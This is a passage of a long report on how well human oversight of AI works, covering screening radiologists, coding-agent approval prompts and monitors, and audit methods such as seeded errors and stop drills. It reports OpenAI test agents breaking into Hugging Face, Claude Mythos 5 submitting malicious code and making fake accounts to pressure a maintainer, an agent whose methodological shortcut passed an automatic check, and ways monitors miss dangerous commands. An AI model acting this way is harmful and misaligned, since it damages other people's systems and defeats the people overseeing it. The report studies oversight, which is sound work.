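The study measured what the work was like, not how many faults the tutors caught. It had no comparison group, and the tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks. The filter, the most popular change, might even make detection worse. Tutors liked it because it let them choose the most stimulating conversations, but they could miss faults that occur mainly in dull ones. A deployer could keep the filter and still assign each tutor a few conversations at random.

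### Radiologists who caught the software's misses

Successful oversight is hard to find in public records. If Uber's driver had looked up three seconds earlier and braked, the NTSB would have had no crash to investigate. Many failures also stay hidden. Cigna's review times became public only because journalists obtained internal documents. Publicized cases therefore don't show how often oversight succeeds or fails.

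Routine data from a whole programme are more informative. In January 2025, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues published a study of AI in Germany's breast-cancer screening programme in *Nature Medicine*. It covered about 460,000 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The software labelled many X-ray examinations as normal, but radiologists still read them and made the decisions, so they were in the loop.

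The radiologists overruled the software on about 8,000 examinations that it had labelled normal, sending them for further discussion. They called back about 1,900 of the women and found 20 cancers. People thus caught 20 of the software's errors during ordinary work, with about 95 recalls for each one. Such a ratio is to be expected when errors are rare, even if the radiologists are good at their job.

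The software also prompted radiologists to take a second look at examinations they had judged clear but it had rated highly suspicious. The radiologists received nearly 4,000 of these alerts. They accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and dismissed the other 73%. Some of those dismissals were probably right, since most suspicious-looking images turn out to be harmless. But women who weren't called back had no immediate further tests, so the study can't show how many cancers the radiologists dismissed along with the false alarms, or how many both they and the software missed.

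Screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the groups may have differed in ways that the researchers couldn't fully correct for. The comparison also measures what the AI added to the radiologists' work. To measure the value of the radiologists' oversight, the researchers would need to know what would have happened if the software had decided alone, and a screening programme can't ethically try that on patients.

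## Can people oversee AI agents that take thousands of actions?

People can't usefully approve thousands of actions one at a time. In one experiment, paid testers who had to approve a coding agent's commands let through 86% of the dangerous ones. Software or fixed rules therefore have to pick out the few actions a person needs to see, and the quality of the oversight is limited by how well they do this.

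Agents are also harder to check than loan software because their actions depend on one another. A loan officer can judge each application separately. But suppose the bank tells an agent to move its old loan records into a new database, and the agent takes 5,000 actions, including opening files, writing short programs and deleting duplicates. Whether a deletion at action 3,000 is sensible may depend on something the agent assumed at action 40.

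### Four ways to step in

| Method | What the person does | Role | Main difficulty with 5,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | Agrees to each action before the agent takes it | In the loop | At ten seconds a prompt, they take 14 hours |
| Live monitoring | Watches the agent and can stop it | On the loop | The agent may act faster than the person can read |
| Review afterwards | Checks the result and the log | On the loop, asynchronous | Any harm has already happened |
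| Limits set beforehand | Decides which files, tools and actions the agent may use | On the loop, anticipatory | The person has to foresee what could go wrong |

Most products combine these methods. Claude Code, for example, is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Its users can approve actions, interrupt the agent, inspect its changes later and write rules about what it may do. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how people use these controls.

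### What users of a coding agent do

People approve less and interrupt more as they gain experience, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. People who had used the agent about ten times interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. The median turn, measured from when the agent started work until it stopped, lasted about 45 seconds, but by early January one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

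Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which would be a shift from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight. That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of vigilance. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

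Users rarely refuse when they are asked to approve an agent's actions. They accepted 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August. Most commands are harmless, so neither figure proves that users are careless.

Anthropic tested carefulness more directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring, and planted a clearly dangerous command in one prompt partway through each session. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

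Auto mode, in which a separate AI model checks the agent's actions, blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so having a person approve every command as well would have raised the share caught to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the product and was arguing for a new default setting. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than programmers protecting their own databases. The study doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused. Still, real programmers would need more than six times the testers' hit rate to match the automatic check.

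Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and the comparison leaves out unflagged sessions.

People seem to pay more attention to plans. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some rejections probably reflect taste, but a plan is short and arrives while the user is still thinking about the task. A bank officer might do more good by questioning a one-page migration plan than by approving 5,000 commands, if the agent then follows the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, without checking that it was.

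### What human review costs

Many companies have avoided the problem by keeping their agents' runs short. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 who reported how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. Of the 31 who described how they evaluated their agents, 74% relied on people to check the outputs.

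The researchers also interviewed 20 teams. Sixteen had their agents follow a fixed sequence of tasks, with little freedom to plan. One team let its agent read live systems but not change them, so an engineer had to act on whatever the agent reported.

These figures come from 2025, when agents could do less on their own, and from people the researchers reached largely through their own networks and events. They also don't show how carefully anyone checked. If the bank's agent stopped every ten steps, it would interrupt the officer 500 times during the migration, and she might soon click as automatically as Anthropic's testers did.

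A company can reduce the number of checks by sending a person only the doubtful cases. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) worked out how much review that still takes. They had 16 AI systems audit 750 hospital cases, answering questions such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence, and cases below a cut-off went to a human reviewer. The researchers chose the cut-off on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

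The reliability of such an arrangement is:

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the share of those accepted cases that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. Chatrath and colleagues assumed h was 90%.

Without human review, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To show with 95% confidence that reliability was at least 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Sonnet 5 needed less because its stated confidence better predicted its mistakes. The formula implies that about 84% of the answers accepted without review were right for Sonnet 5, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values, too few to set a useful cut-off, so a person had to review every case.

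An accuracy target of 76% allows nearly one wrong audit in four, which few hospitals would accept. But once the target reached 85%, every system needed human review of more than 90% of cases. This is partly because reviewers were assumed to be right 90% of the time. If the answers accepted without review are less reliable than that, no cut-off can raise overall accuracy above 90%.

The reviewers might not reach 90% either, because a confidence cut-off tends to leave people with the harder cases. In the heart-sound experiment, which involved a different task, people became less accurate as the AI got worse. GPT-5.4's arrangement would miss the 76% target if reviewers got less than about 80% of their cases right, and Sonnet 5's would miss it below about 68%.

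### Checking a finished run

An agent can also reach an acceptable answer by an unacceptable method. Passi and Singh studied this in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, they describe an agent that had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to average the speeds for each fly and then across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all.

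By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The same shortcut could have produced a wrong answer with another set of flies. The team found the fault only by tracing what the agent had done.

The team also has to watch for errors that leave a result looking normal. For example, the programming language Python counts from zero while MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can attach every label to the wrong video frame. To check quickly for larger mistakes, the researcher uses a graph on which the movements of a fly's left and right legs should alternate. The graph would not reveal a one-frame shift in the labels, because the legs would still alternate.

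Reading the whole log is rarely practical. In an example from Passi and Singh, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. Reading those messages would take about half an hour. Asking an agent to explain its actions is quicker, but Passi and Singh warn that such explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

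They want builders to show overseers a few well-chosen signs of trouble, like the leg graph, and to let them click on part of a result to see how the agent produced it. They also want employers to give overseers time and the authority to halt a run. Their detailed cases come from one laboratory, whose team examined finished runs, so the cases are better evidence about reviewing a log than about watching an agent live.

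Someone checking a failed run may have to go back a long way to find the error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model trace 95 failed runs to the point where the error entered. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, but usually no agent acted on it. An overseer who read the right message could have caught many of these errors before the run failed. However, most of the runs had at most a few dozen steps, and finding that message among 5,000 actions would be much harder.

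### Does the work wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has a task to finish and must also judge a stream of requests from the agent, so she starts approving them without much thought. The agent also does the work that used to keep her skills up. If developers then use her approvals as a sign of success in training the next version, that version may learn to produce confident plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next overseer's job even harder.

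The evidence is best for the first step. Anthropic's testers went from refusing about 17% of dangerous commands to about 5% within a single session. Mitchell and colleagues base the loss of skill mainly on studies of AI use in general and on developers' own accounts, which don't show how much worse someone becomes at overseeing agents after a year. They present the training effect as a possibility.

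One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people evaluate a search engine's results, whereas authorising an agent's actions requires them to keep track of a whole plan as it unfolds. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often, which may be a sign of adaptation, but even a user who has learnt when to step in can get tired after 50 prompts.

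Mitchell and colleagues propose reducing fatigue through measures such as enforced breaks and reviewing a completed batch of work instead of single commands. They also propose ways to preserve skill, for example by having people regularly do the task without AI. They suggest planting errors and tracking whether people approve faster over time, but warn that an employer could use such records to monitor staff for other purposes.

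The overseer's skill matters even if software does most of the checking. If the software alerts her once a week, she joins a run she hasn't followed, after something has gone wrong.

### Four and a half days at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the first recovered action came at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from those 107 hours and 46 minutes, or one every 22 seconds on average.

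That pace is the combined activity of about 1,200 agents, which were active between 7 and 13 July according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Their activity was uneven. They spent roughly two and a half days of that period inside Hugging Face's own systems, according to the company's timeline, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Even at the average pace, if a person needed two minutes to understand each action, keeping up would have taken six people reading day and night.

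People ended the break-in at Hugging Face after software detected it. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection largely to its own AI. According to SecurityBrief UK, a language model sorted the security records, and the combination of several signals revealed the intrusion.

OpenAI took longer to understand what had happened. On 16 July, it asked Hugging Face whether the attack Hugging Face had just disclosed had affected OpenAI. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access a week earlier.

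OpenAI's response time was probably far longer than four and a half days. The behaviour behind the break-in had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company concedes some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

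Human review worked better in a test that the UK AI Security Institute ran the same month. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer stopped the most serious attempt, and the institute says no harm resulted. Code from outsiders normally has no effect on a project until a maintainer accepts it, so reviewers can take as long as they need. At Hugging Face, the agents' actions took effect without anyone's approval, and each hour of delay allowed about 160 more actions.

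### Moving the decision earlier

Pausing an agent only before irreversible actions would remove most of the prompts. In its February study, Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the bank's agent would ask the officer 40 times in 5,000 actions. If she spent two minutes on each request, she would finish in 80 minutes.

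Harm can also build up from steps that look reversible. If the agent misreads the dates in thousands of loan records, the bank can correct them only if somebody notices before the originals are deleted. Restoring a saved state may not help either. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

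An automatic detector can check far more actions than a person can and alert a person only when needed. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude Code usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it goes back to prompting the user. In tests Anthropic published in March, the detector wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, false alarms would reach 20 after about 5,000 actions, so the bank's officer might get one unnecessary call during the whole migration.

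The misses are more serious. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that the detector is better than constant approvals, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. If an agent tried ten such commands in a long run, and each had an independent 11% chance of getting through, at least one would get through 69% of the time.

In the March tests, the detector missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the detector had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. The user could have corrected that error quickly, but users aren't asked about commands the detector allows. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

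Even with a detector that can halt the agent, someone must respond to its alerts, or the agent must be able to stop safely without human help. OpenAI is building a system that aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a severe incident and to pause the activity if nobody responds quickly enough. An agent working at the average pace of the Hugging Face break-in could take about 80 more actions in 30 minutes. Pausing isn't always safe, because if the bank's agent stopped halfway through, some loan records would be in the new database and some in the old, and the bank would need to know which copy to use.

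Permissions fixed in advance work even if nobody notices a fault. If the agent can read the old loan records but can't delete them, the originals survive even if it badly misunderstands its task. But people tend to grant too many permissions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting it run certain commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules that were almost as broad. Auto mode now ignores such broad rules.

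Detailed instructions can narrow what an agent does, but they take work to write. Passi and Singh observed biologists arguing over how much of the method to give an agent. If the prompt was short, the agent had to guess at steps that a biologist would take for granted, but writing a long one meant doing much of the thinking that the scientists wanted to delegate.

All these measures still depend on human judgement, but people exercise it earlier. Someone has to decide which actions count as irreversible, what the detector should block and which files the agent may touch. This is mostly an improvement, since an engineer can spend a day testing one rule, while an officer facing her two-hundredth prompt may give it a few seconds. But a mistake in the rule will affect every run until someone corrects it, and the engineer can't foresee every task people will give the agent.

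None of them would have caught the agent that used one fly to represent the group, either, because it did nothing irreversible, dangerous or forbidden. Finding that kind of error takes someone who knows the subject and checks how the agent did the work. Before deleting its old database, the bank could have an officer compare 50 randomly chosen loan records with the originals. If the agent had got 5% of the records wrong, the sample would have a 92% chance of including at least one wrong record.

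## How can an auditor test whether oversight works?

An auditor can check that the parts of oversight exist, or measure whether the people using them catch errors. Langer and colleagues describe a range of methods between these two approaches, from checklists to experiments. Checklists cost far less than experiments, but oversight that catches no errors can still pass them. Experiments measure performance, though their results may not apply to another workplace.

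### What a checklist can settle

The sample checklist items that Langer and colleagues give are close to the wording of Article 14. They include that the system has a stop button, that the overseer has had adequate training, and that someone has made her aware of her tendency to trust AI too much. A bank could tick all three on the day it installs its loan software, before the loan officer has caught a single error. Adding items, such as the overseer's skills or the length of her shifts, doesn't solve this, because the list could go on forever.

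Checklists are better at showing that oversight fails than that it works. If an officer has no authority to change a result, an auditor can conclude without an experiment that she can't correct one. It therefore makes sense to start with the checklist and run experiments only on arrangements that pass it. Langer and colleagues similarly suggest running an experiment when the checklist doesn't give a clear enough result.

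The item on automation bias is the weakest, since almost any training course would satisfy it. Laux and Ruschemeier add that, by focusing on providers, the AI Act neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. An auditor would learn more by measuring the bias itself, which the draft European standard may require.

Experiments need people who can design and interpret them, such as psychologists, and one study is often not enough. The tests below are smaller than a full research study, and a bank could run most of them with its own staff and an outside statistician.

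### Planting known errors

In a seeded-error test, the auditor first lists ways the loan software could fail, such as misreading self-employed incomes or mixing up two applicants with the same name. The auditor then prepares files with those errors, mixes them with sound files and has the officers review them all on their usual screens, with the usual two minutes per file. From the files the officers flag, the auditor calculates a hit rate and a false-alarm rate.

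The test should also check whether the person overseeing the system corrects the error properly. In an example from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose. The doctor has to spot it, mark it as wrong and enter the right dose, because replacing it with another unsuitable dose wouldn't protect the patient.

Finding out why an officer failed to correct an error helps because the remedies differ. Gaube and colleagues list conditions that monitoring and intervention depend on, and an auditor can check these for each uncorrected error. If the payslip wasn't on the screen, the officer needs a better screen. If she saw the wrong income but thought it didn't matter, she needs training. Neither a better screen nor training would help if she recognised the error but lacked permission to change the result.

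### Test environment or live work?

AESIA recommends that providers build in a "forced error" mode, which makes the system deliberately produce some wrong outputs. The deployer uses it before the system goes live, and again later to train staff. AESIA confines this mode to test environments with realistic data, because using it in live operation could lead to real errors.

Airports test screeners during live work with threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. According to *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005), the screener gets a message when she catches a projected image and when she fails to react to one within a set time. If she raises an alarm when the machine has added nothing, she gets a message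 that no image was projected, so she knows that whatever she saw is really in the bag.

Many airports use threat image projection because real threats are rare, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022). The EDPS recommends it as a model for keeping people who oversee automated decisions attentive.

Live tests measure the attention people pay during ordinary work. They also make targets less rare, which may stop people from becoming too reluctant to raise an alarm. This benefit complicates the results, because if an airport stopped adding the test images, its screeners might catch fewer real threats than their last scores suggest.

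AESIA's worry is justified if the auditor plants the error in a real person's case. If the bank altered a real applicant's income and the officer missed it, that applicant could lose the loan. At the airport, the bag doesn't change, and the machine reveals the test within moments. The bank can get similar protection by inventing applicants and having its software intercept their letters. A hospital could invent patients whose prescriptions never reach a pump. The interception might fail, so someone has to test it first.

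For approvals of this kind, live tests with invented cases seem the better choice. Test environments are safer where the overseer's reaction could do harm. For example, a control-room operator who thinks a fake pressure drop is real might cut off a gas supply.

### How many errors to plant

Suppose the bank wants to show that its officers catch at least 90% of faults. If their true hit rate were exactly 90%, they would catch all of n seeded errors with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 4.7% for 29 errors. Catching 29 out of 29 therefore shows with 95% confidence that the hit rate is at least 90%. To show a hit rate of at least 95% with the same confidence, the officers would have to catch 59 out of 59.

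A test that allows some misses has to be longer.

| Misses allowed | Errors needed to show at least 90% | Errors needed to show at least 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 |

The bank has to choose a row before it starts. If it plans for 29 errors, sees a miss and then continues to 46, it has two chances to pass, and the 95% confidence no longer holds. Publishing only the best result is worse. If a provider ran the 29-error test on 20 groups of officers whose true hit rate was 90%, there would be a 62% chance that at least one group would catch all 29. An auditor therefore needs to see every test, including the abandoned ones.

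Short tests also fail many good overseers. Officers with a true hit rate of 95% would catch all 29 cases only 23% of the time. A bank that expects its officers to be only slightly better than the target should plan a longer test that allows a few misses.

If the bank wants an estimate instead of a pass-or-fail result, it should report a range. Officers who catch 45 of 50 errors have a measured hit rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 79% to 96%. If they catch 180 of 200, the hit rate is the same, but the interval narrows to about 85% to 93%. Quadrupling the number of errors roughly halves the width of the interval.

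False alarms need the same treatment. If the officers wrongly flag 5 of 50 sound files, their false-alarm rate is 10%, with an interval from about 4% to 21%. At a bank with 204 sound results a day, this range could mean 9 to 44 needless flags daily.

The share of faulty files in a test also matters, because people tend to catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. About 3% of files at the bank are faulty, so a realistic test with 50 errors would need nearly 1,700 files and, at two minutes each, take 56 hours. If half of the files were faulty, the test would need only 100 files and take a little over three hours, but it would probably overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch in normal work. Live seeding avoids most of this problem. Two invented faulty files a day would add four minutes to the daily review, raise the share of faulty files only from about 3% to 4%, and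 produce 50 test errors in 25 working days.

All these calculations assume that the seeded errors are a random sample of the faults that matter and that each is a separate trial. Fifty versions of the same misread payslip are closer to one trial than to fifty. If ten officers get five errors each, the combined result measures the team's performance, and one officer could miss all five without this being apparent from the total.

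### Unannounced stop drills

The auditor needs a drill to test whether anyone can halt the system, because a seeded error in a single file doesn't test that. For example, the auditor could feed in invented applications that the software wrongly refuses because they all name the same employer. The auditor then measures the time from when the first wrong refusal appears on the officer's screen until the bank has held back the last of the faulty letters, which may be some time after she presses the stop button. The auditor also notes when the officer opened the cases, when she decided to act and when the software halted, so that the bank can see how long each step took.

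A drill in which the officer has to discover the fault herself tests the whole response, while phoning her and asking her to stop the system at once tests only whether the override is available. Both tests are useful, because if she fails the full drill but passes the phone test, the controls work and the problem is in noticing the fault or deciding to act.

The officers shouldn't know the date of a drill in advance, and drills should include the times when an attempt to stop the system is most likely to fail, such as nights, holidays and the hours after a software update. A drill on a weekday morning with the most experienced officer on duty would reveal little about how well oversight works at other times.

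Drills are better at finding specific failures in the oversight process than at estimating how often it succeeds. A single drill can reveal, for example, that nobody on the night shift has the password. If 17 out of 20 drills succeed in time, the observed success rate is 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 95%, and few organisations will want to stage even 20 drills a year.

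The drill should continue after the system is stopped. AESIA wants a business continuity plan as well as an off switch. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the British regulator's guidance for auditing AI, suggests having a fallback and agreeing how long it can be used while developers fix the system. The auditor can have officers decide a few invented applications by hand, then restart the software and check whether any files were lost or decided twice. For an insulin pump or a car, the whole drill should be run on a test bench or in a simulator.

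### Logs and blind re-review

The ICO expects organisations to log when and why reviewers override an AI decision, and what they took into account. An auditor can use these records to find approvals that took four seconds, officers who never disagree with the software, and files whose payslips nobody opened. The EDPS also wants auditors to check whether people see the system's answer before or after forming their own view, which time stamps can show.

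Because logs don't contain the right answers, the auditor has experienced reviewers decide a sample of cases again, without seeing what the software or the officer decided. People tend to start from an answer they have already seen, as the Greek teachers did with the suggested marks. The EDPS distinguishes two forms of the "four-eyes principle", in which a second person checks a decision. The second person can review the first one's decision, or both can judge the case separately at the same time. An audit needs separate judgements because they are independent.

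The sample must include results that the officer did not stop, because any faults she missed are among them. Suppose the software produces 4,200 results in a month and the officer stops 280. Reviewers re-decide all 280 and find that 80 were faulty. They also re-decide 400 of the 3,920 she did not stop and find four faults, or 1%. At that rate, she missed about 39 faults in total, so her estimated hit rate, the share of faulty results she stopped, is 80 out of 119, or 67%.

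This estimate is rough, because four faults in 400 files are consistent with a true rate of about 0.3% to 2.5%, which puts her hit rate between 45% and 88%. The auditor could narrow the range by re-reviewing more files, or by taking more of them from groups where faults are likely. The EDPS recommends closer sampling of high-risk and low-confidence cases. The auditor then has to correct for the uneven sampling. If self-employed applicants make up 10% of the files but half of the sample, their error rate should still count for only 10% of the overall rate.

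Auditors also need to sample both favourable and unfavourable decisions. The ICO notes that a recruiting manager may consider a successful candidate's whole profile but reject another with a click because of a low score. An auditor who looked only at the people hired would wrongly conclude that the human review was thorough.

The reviewers will miss some faults themselves, but an auditor can estimate how many by having two of them work separately. Suppose one finds 40 faults and the other finds 30, and 24 faults are on both lists. The second reviewer found 60% of the first one's faults (24 out of 40), so her 30 are probably about 60% of the total, which would be 50. Together they found 46, which leaves about four that both missed. The true number missed is likely to be higher, because subtle errors are hard for everyone to see.

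### With and without the person

The most direct evidence that oversight works comes from comparing results with and without the overseer. The auditor can do this if the log records both the software's proposal and the officer's decision, and the re-review has established which was right.

In the example, the software alone would have made about 119 faulty decisions in the month. The officer stopped 80 of them, but she also stopped 200 sound ones. If a stop only means that a colleague takes another look the next day, she has prevented 80 faulty decisions and briefly delayed 200 sound ones, which is probably worthwhile. If a stop reverses the decision, the bank ends up with about 239 wrong decisions, twice as many as without her. Oversight with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate can therefore be useful or harmful, depending on what happens after she intervenes.

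Comparing oversight with no oversight in live use would often be unethical, because it would leave known risks unchecked. The auditor can instead replay recorded cases or compare two forms of oversight. For example, the bank could randomly assign applications to required approval or a two-hour veto window, then have reviewers who don't know which method was used check the results. That would provide some of the missing evidence on whether required approval is safer.

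Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, proposes that public agencies run experiments before they adopt an algorithm. The first experiments would test members of the public using the algorithm in a laboratory, because such studies are quick and cheap, and later ones would test the staff who would use it at work. The agency would adopt the algorithm only if it improved the staff's decisions and they showed they could oversee it, and would keep monitoring them afterwards. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight and found none that required people and algorithm to pass a test together before deployment.

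### Four measures and how to game them

| Measure | What it shows | What it can't show | How to meet it without better oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | Whether an action takes effect before the harm | Whether it was the right action | Start the clock at the alert instead of the first sign of trouble |
| Override rate | How often people depart from the system's answer | Whether they were right to | Set a quota, which staff fill with changes that don't matter |
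| Override availability | How often someone could have stepped in | Whether that person would notice the need | Hold drills only when the office is fully staffed |
| Hit rate | The share of known faults that people catch | How they do on other kinds of fault, or how many false alarms they raise | Plant obvious errors, or flag nearly everything |

The override rate is the easiest of these measures to collect, but also the easiest to misread, because it doesn't show whether the overrides were correct. Suppose two officers each review the same 210 results, six of which are faulty. If one overrides exactly those six and the other overrides only six sound results, both have an override rate of 2.9%.

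The EDPS rightly treats a low override rate as a reason to look closer, but not as proof that oversight is failing. It cites an external audit of VioGén, an algorithm that Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, which found that officers followed the algorithm's recommendations in 95% of cases. At that rate, the officers could be correcting every mistake if the algorithm is right 95% of the time. If it is right only 80% of the time, they leave at least 15 mistakes uncorrected in every 100 cases.

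A high override rate is no more reassuring than a low one. The Italian and German professionals in the JRC's experiment often rejected the AI's preferred applicant, but their decisions still reproduced its bias. Green criticises guidance that treats frequent disagreement as a sign of meaningful review, because people often make decisions worse when they override algorithms. He cites studies in which judges departed from risk scores in punitive and racially biased ways. He argues that if an algorithm needs constant overriding, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

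The ICO wants organisations to document their target accuracy, the error they will tolerate and the size of their samples, but it suggests no figures. A bank should at least set targets for both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and have someone outside the lending department choose the seeded errors.

### When the test itself misleads

People who know they are being tested usually try harder. The bank can tell officers that some files are invented without telling them which, and spread those files over months. The auditor can also check the logs for changes in how officers work. If they spend four minutes on a file during a test and two minutes in normal work, the test hasn't measured how they normally review files.

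Seeded errors may be easier to spot than real ones. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 55% of the largest planted errors but only 29% of the smallest. If 70% of real errors were the smallest size, 20% medium and 10% the largest, the same experts would catch about 34% of them, but a provider that planted only the largest errors could truthfully report 55%.

Blind re-review of ordinary files is a better source of real errors for testing than complaints, appeals and earlier re-reviews, because it can turn up errors that nobody has complained about. Auditors can also reuse errors from those other sources, but somebody has already noticed them, so they are probably easier to spot than average.

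The ICO also suggests "mystery shopping", in which someone gives a reviewer deliberately misleading information if she disagrees with the AI. The ICO doesn't explain how this would work. Perhaps the aim is to test whether a reviewer who has rightly overruled the system changes her mind when given a bad argument for the system's answer. That would be worth testing, because a reviewer who spots errors but backs down is of little use.

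Fairness is harder to test, because the hit rate depends on which definition of fairness the bank chooses. To rely less on that choice, the auditor can prepare two versions of the same file that differ only in the applicant's sex, and give each version to a different, randomly chosen group of officers. If the groups treat the two versions differently by more than chance would explain, the treatment is unfair under most definitions, even if nobody can say which decision was correct.

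Test results also go out of date. AESIA advises special care whenever a provider releases a new version of the model or its data. Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat tests and whether a change of staff should trigger a new one. Repeating a full test after every update could be unworkable if the provider releases updates weekly. A sensible compromise might be a short test of what changed after each update and a full test once a year, with an extra full test if review times or override rates shift sharply. The seeded errors need updating as well. If the new version no longer misreads self-employed incomes, officers who are good at catching that error may be unprepared for its new mistakes.

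### A good score for a bad system

Better testing doesn't remove Green's more basic objection, which is that rules requiring human oversight make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can praise its algorithm for being more accurate than people, then answer criticism of it by pointing to the person who checks it. When something goes wrong, that person gets the blame, though the agency's leaders chose the system.

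One of Green's examples is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court on COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The court let judges consider the scores in sentencing as long as they kept their own discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the scores can improve sentencing only if they change some sentences, so courts have no reason to use them if they are never allowed to change one.

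In another example, Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after their face-recognition system made a false match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work. According to Green, the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Given that figure, a good test score can mean little. Suppose a detective checks 100 matches, of which 96 are false, and rejects 90% of the false ones, a rate that could pass many audits. About ten false matches would still get through, alongside at most four true ones, so roughly 70% of the matches she confirmed would be wrong. An auditor who reported only the 90% rejection rate would make the system look much safer than it is.

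Green also argues that even perfect checking would not justify some systems. If police surveillance by face recognition is unjust in itself, it remains unjust even when the matches are accurate, and a good overseer makes it harder to argue for a ban. This argument doesn't depend on the evidence that people are poor overseers, so it would still apply if they improved.

He proposes scrutinizing the institution instead. An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, show that the algorithm is reliable, and provide evidence that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. He points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval since 2018 before using surveillance technology.

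Johann Laux also proposed an institutional solution in 2023, but kept a larger role for human overseers. He suggested designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong motives, much as democracies do with people in power. The EDPS sets out his six principles. Organisations should justify their systems in writing, and auditors should serve limited terms so that they don't grow too close to the companies they check. Several people should share decisions, and no supervisory body should have too wide a mandate. People should be able to challenge decisions in court, and organisations should publish how their oversight works, including its test results.

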